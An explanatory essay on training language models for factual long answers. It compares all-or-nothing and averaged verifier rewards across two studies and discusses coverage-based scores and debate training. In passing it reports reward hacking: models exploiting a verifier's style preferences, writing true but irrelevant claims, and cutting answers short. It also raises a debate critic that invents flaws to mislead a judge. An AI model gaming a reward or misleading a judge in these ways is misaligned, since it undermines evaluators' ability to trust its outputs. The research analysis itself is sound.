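### An all-or-nothing reward for factual answers

None of the debate experiments rewards a long answer for the share of its claims that are true. Researchers have compared averaged and all-or-nothing rewards for such answers, but without a debate. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, on factual requests from real conversations with chatbots. They had collected up to ten relevant web pages for each request.

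Their all-or-nothing reward works as follows:

1. The model writes an answer.
2. A search program selects the eight passages from the stored pages that best match the answer.
3. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, reads the whole answer together with these passages.
4. The reward is 1 if this verifier finds no contradiction between them, and 0 if it finds any.

The rule is more lenient than a demand that every claim have support, since a false claim passes if the passages don't mention the subject. The averaged reward was the answer's VeriScore, the share of its claims that the documents support. Both training methods used GRPO and a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

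| | Before training | Averaged reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Unsupported claims in biographies alone | 76.2% | 51.7% | 45.8% |
| Wrong answers to short questions | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| AlpacaEval, a test of helpfulness | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Average of ten tests of other skills, including AlpacaEval | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

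Both rewards made long answers much more accurate. The all-or-nothing reward did slightly better, almost entirely because of the biographies. Its lead was wider for the smaller model, which made 37.7% unsupported claims with it and 46.9% with the averaged reward. The clearest difference was in helpfulness, where Qwen3-8B lost over 12 points with the averaged reward and less than one with the all-or-nothing reward. Performance on mathematics and coding changed little with either.

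The all-or-nothing reward made answers shorter. The average biography went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model had mostly learned to leave out what it didn't know. On short questions, "I don't know" also earned a reward of 1, and the model declined to answer 55% of PopQA, a test of facts about both well-known and obscure subjects. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22% to 40%. When the researchers told it to guess anyway, it was right about as often as before training, so it hadn't forgotten the facts.

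These results are surprising because an answer with 30 uncertain claims would rarely be flawless. The verifier's lenience must have helped, and the training requests were probably easier than biographies of obscure people. A model can also earn its first rewards quickly by dropping doubtful claims. But with a weaker penalty for drifting from the original model, the all-or-nothing reward made the model cut too much, and its answers became very short and uninformative.

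The two main rewards differ in more than averaging, because one looks for contradictions in the whole answer and the other looks for support claim by claim. Chen and colleagues therefore tried three variations:

- VeriScore with a cut-off, which pays 1 if at least half of the claims have support and 0 otherwise. It remained sensitive to writing style, and answers became less helpful.
- The share of claims that the documents don't contradict. The model learned to write true but less relevant statements.
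- A rating from 0 to 10 for factual accuracy, given by the same verifier that had given the all-or-nothing verdict. The model exploited the verifier's preference for certain styles.

The comparison with the rating is the closest to a direct test of a graded score against a verdict, because both used the same verifier. A grader choosing among eleven ratings may give an answer an extra point for its tone or structure, and training can accumulate these gains. A yes-or-no verdict leaves less room for this, since a better tone doesn't remove a contradiction. But the results come from one team and one pair of small models, and a verdict can be exploited too, as happened when one model learned to write very short answers.

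Neither main reward accounts for material flaws. The averaged reward still favours medicine answer A, with its fatal dose, over B. The all-or-nothing reward gives both answers 0 if the documents cover the errors. If A just leaves out the fatal dose, its score rises to 1 under both rewards. The patient is no longer in danger, but the answer still doesn't say how much to take.

### A comparison that found little difference

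In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained five models with each of the two rewards, as baselines for their own method. They scored the trained models on five sets of requests for long answers. Their measure, described below, combines accuracy with coverage and runs from 0 to 100.

| Model | Before training | Averaged reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.60 | 59.93 | 59.73 |
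| Qwen3-8B | 65.63 | 65.16 | 65.76 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.49 | 69.15 | 68.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.78 | 59.47 | 60.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.51 | 67.95 | 68.10 |

The two rewards produced results within 0.7 points of each other on every model, and neither improved the two smaller Qwen models much. The studies differ most on Qwen3-8B's biographies. Chen and colleagues found that the share of supported claims rose from 24% to 48% with the averaged reward and to 54% with the all-or-nothing one. Luo and colleagues found that it fell from 31% to 30% with both.

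The teams used different models to check the claims. The averaged reward in the later study also had extra terms for detail and relevance, and these may have prevented the loss of helpfulness found in the earlier study. Researchers also tend to tune other people's methods less carefully than their own, which could explain the weak results for both baselines in the later study and for the averaged reward in the earlier one. Until somebody repeats the comparison with the same data and settings, there is only thin evidence that the all-or-nothing reward is better than an average, and somewhat better evidence that it needn't be worse.

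For the Llama models, nearly all the improvement came from coverage. The share of supported claims in Llama-3.1-8B's answers stayed at about 63%, but the coverage score rose from 68 to 81 under both rewards. The rise is surprising under the all-or-nothing reward, which gives no credit for additional facts, and it contrasts with the earlier study, in which answers became shorter.

### Rewards for coverage

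The measure that Luo and colleagues used shows how a score can count omissions. For an answer with S supported claims out of n, precision is P = S/n and recall is R = S/K, up to a maximum of 1. K is the number of correct claims one would expect, which they set to the median number across all the models' answers to that kind of request. The score is

F₁ = 2PR ÷ (P + R).

With K = 10, A and B keep their scores of 0.9 and 0.6. An answer with only four claims, all true, has perfect precision but a recall of 0.4, so it scores 0.57, and very short answers no longer win easily. But A still scores higher than B, and leaving out the dose altogether would raise A's score from 0.90 to 0.95. Counting facts can discourage short answers in general, but it doesn't ensure that an answer includes the fact the patient needs.

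*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, a different team) put coverage into the training reward itself. As Luo and colleagues set it out, the reward is

r = P + λ ln(1 + S) + μ × relevance,

where another model judges relevance, and the developer chooses the weights λ and μ. Each new supported claim adds less than the one before. The fifth adds 0.18λ, and the twenty-first adds 0.05λ.

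The weight λ determines how big a risk is worth taking. Suppose an answer has nine true claims, and the model could add a tenth that is equally likely to be true or false. Adding it would lower P by 0.05 on average and raise the coverage term by about 0.048λ. Relevance aside, the tenth claim therefore raises the expected reward only if λ is greater than about 1.05. An all-or-nothing reward discourages the claim much more strongly, because adding it cuts the chance of a flawless answer from 1 to 0.5.

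Luo and colleagues derive a rule that could treat the dose differently from the colour of the tablets. Suppose a true claim is worth u₁ and a false one costs u₂, while leaving the claim out is worth 0. The model should then include a claim only if the probability that it is true is at least

u₂ ÷ (u₁ + u₂).

The threshold is 50% if a wrong tablet colour is as bad as a right one is good, and 99% if a wrong dose is 99 times as bad as a right one is good. The experiments, however, used a single threshold for all claims, chosen by testing several values. To use different thresholds, a developer would have to say how bad each kind of error is, which brings back the problem of choosing weights.

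In the main stage of their own method, which uses no reward, they labeled each step in a model's private reasoning as reliable or unreliable, had GPT-5 rewrite the final answer to rely only on the reliable steps, and trained the model to imitate the result. For Qwen3-8B, precision rose from 60% to 71%, recall fell from 79% to 73%, and the combined score rose from 65.6 to 69.1. The method decides claim by claim what to include, whereas an all-or-nothing reward doesn't identify which claims caused a score of zero.

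### From documents to a contest

The factuality experiments suggest that p¹⁰ overstates the difficulty of training with strict verdicts, because a model can drop some of its ten claims or say that it doesn't know. Debate training could benefit in the same way. A generator whose answers keep losing on the year of approval can stop mentioning the year. It might also stop mentioning the dose, depending on how the judge treats omissions, so a critic would need to be able to win by pointing out that something essential is missing.

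The experiments are less informative about the judge. Chen and colleagues' verifier had four times as many parameters as the larger of the two models it checked. It could also consult documents, and a factuality reward is only available where the facts have already been written down. The DeepMind judge was weaker than the debaters and had neither an answer key nor a search engine.

The verifier also had no opponent training to mislead it into rejecting answers, though it could still misread a passage on its own. In a debate, the critic is rewarded when the judge rejects an answer, even if the critic misled the judge. As the critic improves, it may find a slip in every long answer or invent one that the judge believes, and the generator then gets 0 whatever it writes. A fixed verifier that compares answers with documents doesn't become stricter during training, so the success of an all-or-nothing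 reward in that setting doesn't show that one would work against a critic that is learning.

The debate experiments had such a critic, but their problems had a single final answer, so the judge never had to accept an answer with a few minor errors or weigh a fatal dose against four minor errors. To compare verdicts with averaged scores in debate, researchers would have to train a generator and a critic on long answers, once with each reward, and have experts mark the material flaws separately. Without the experts' marks, an apparent improvement could just mean the model had learned to get more minor details right.
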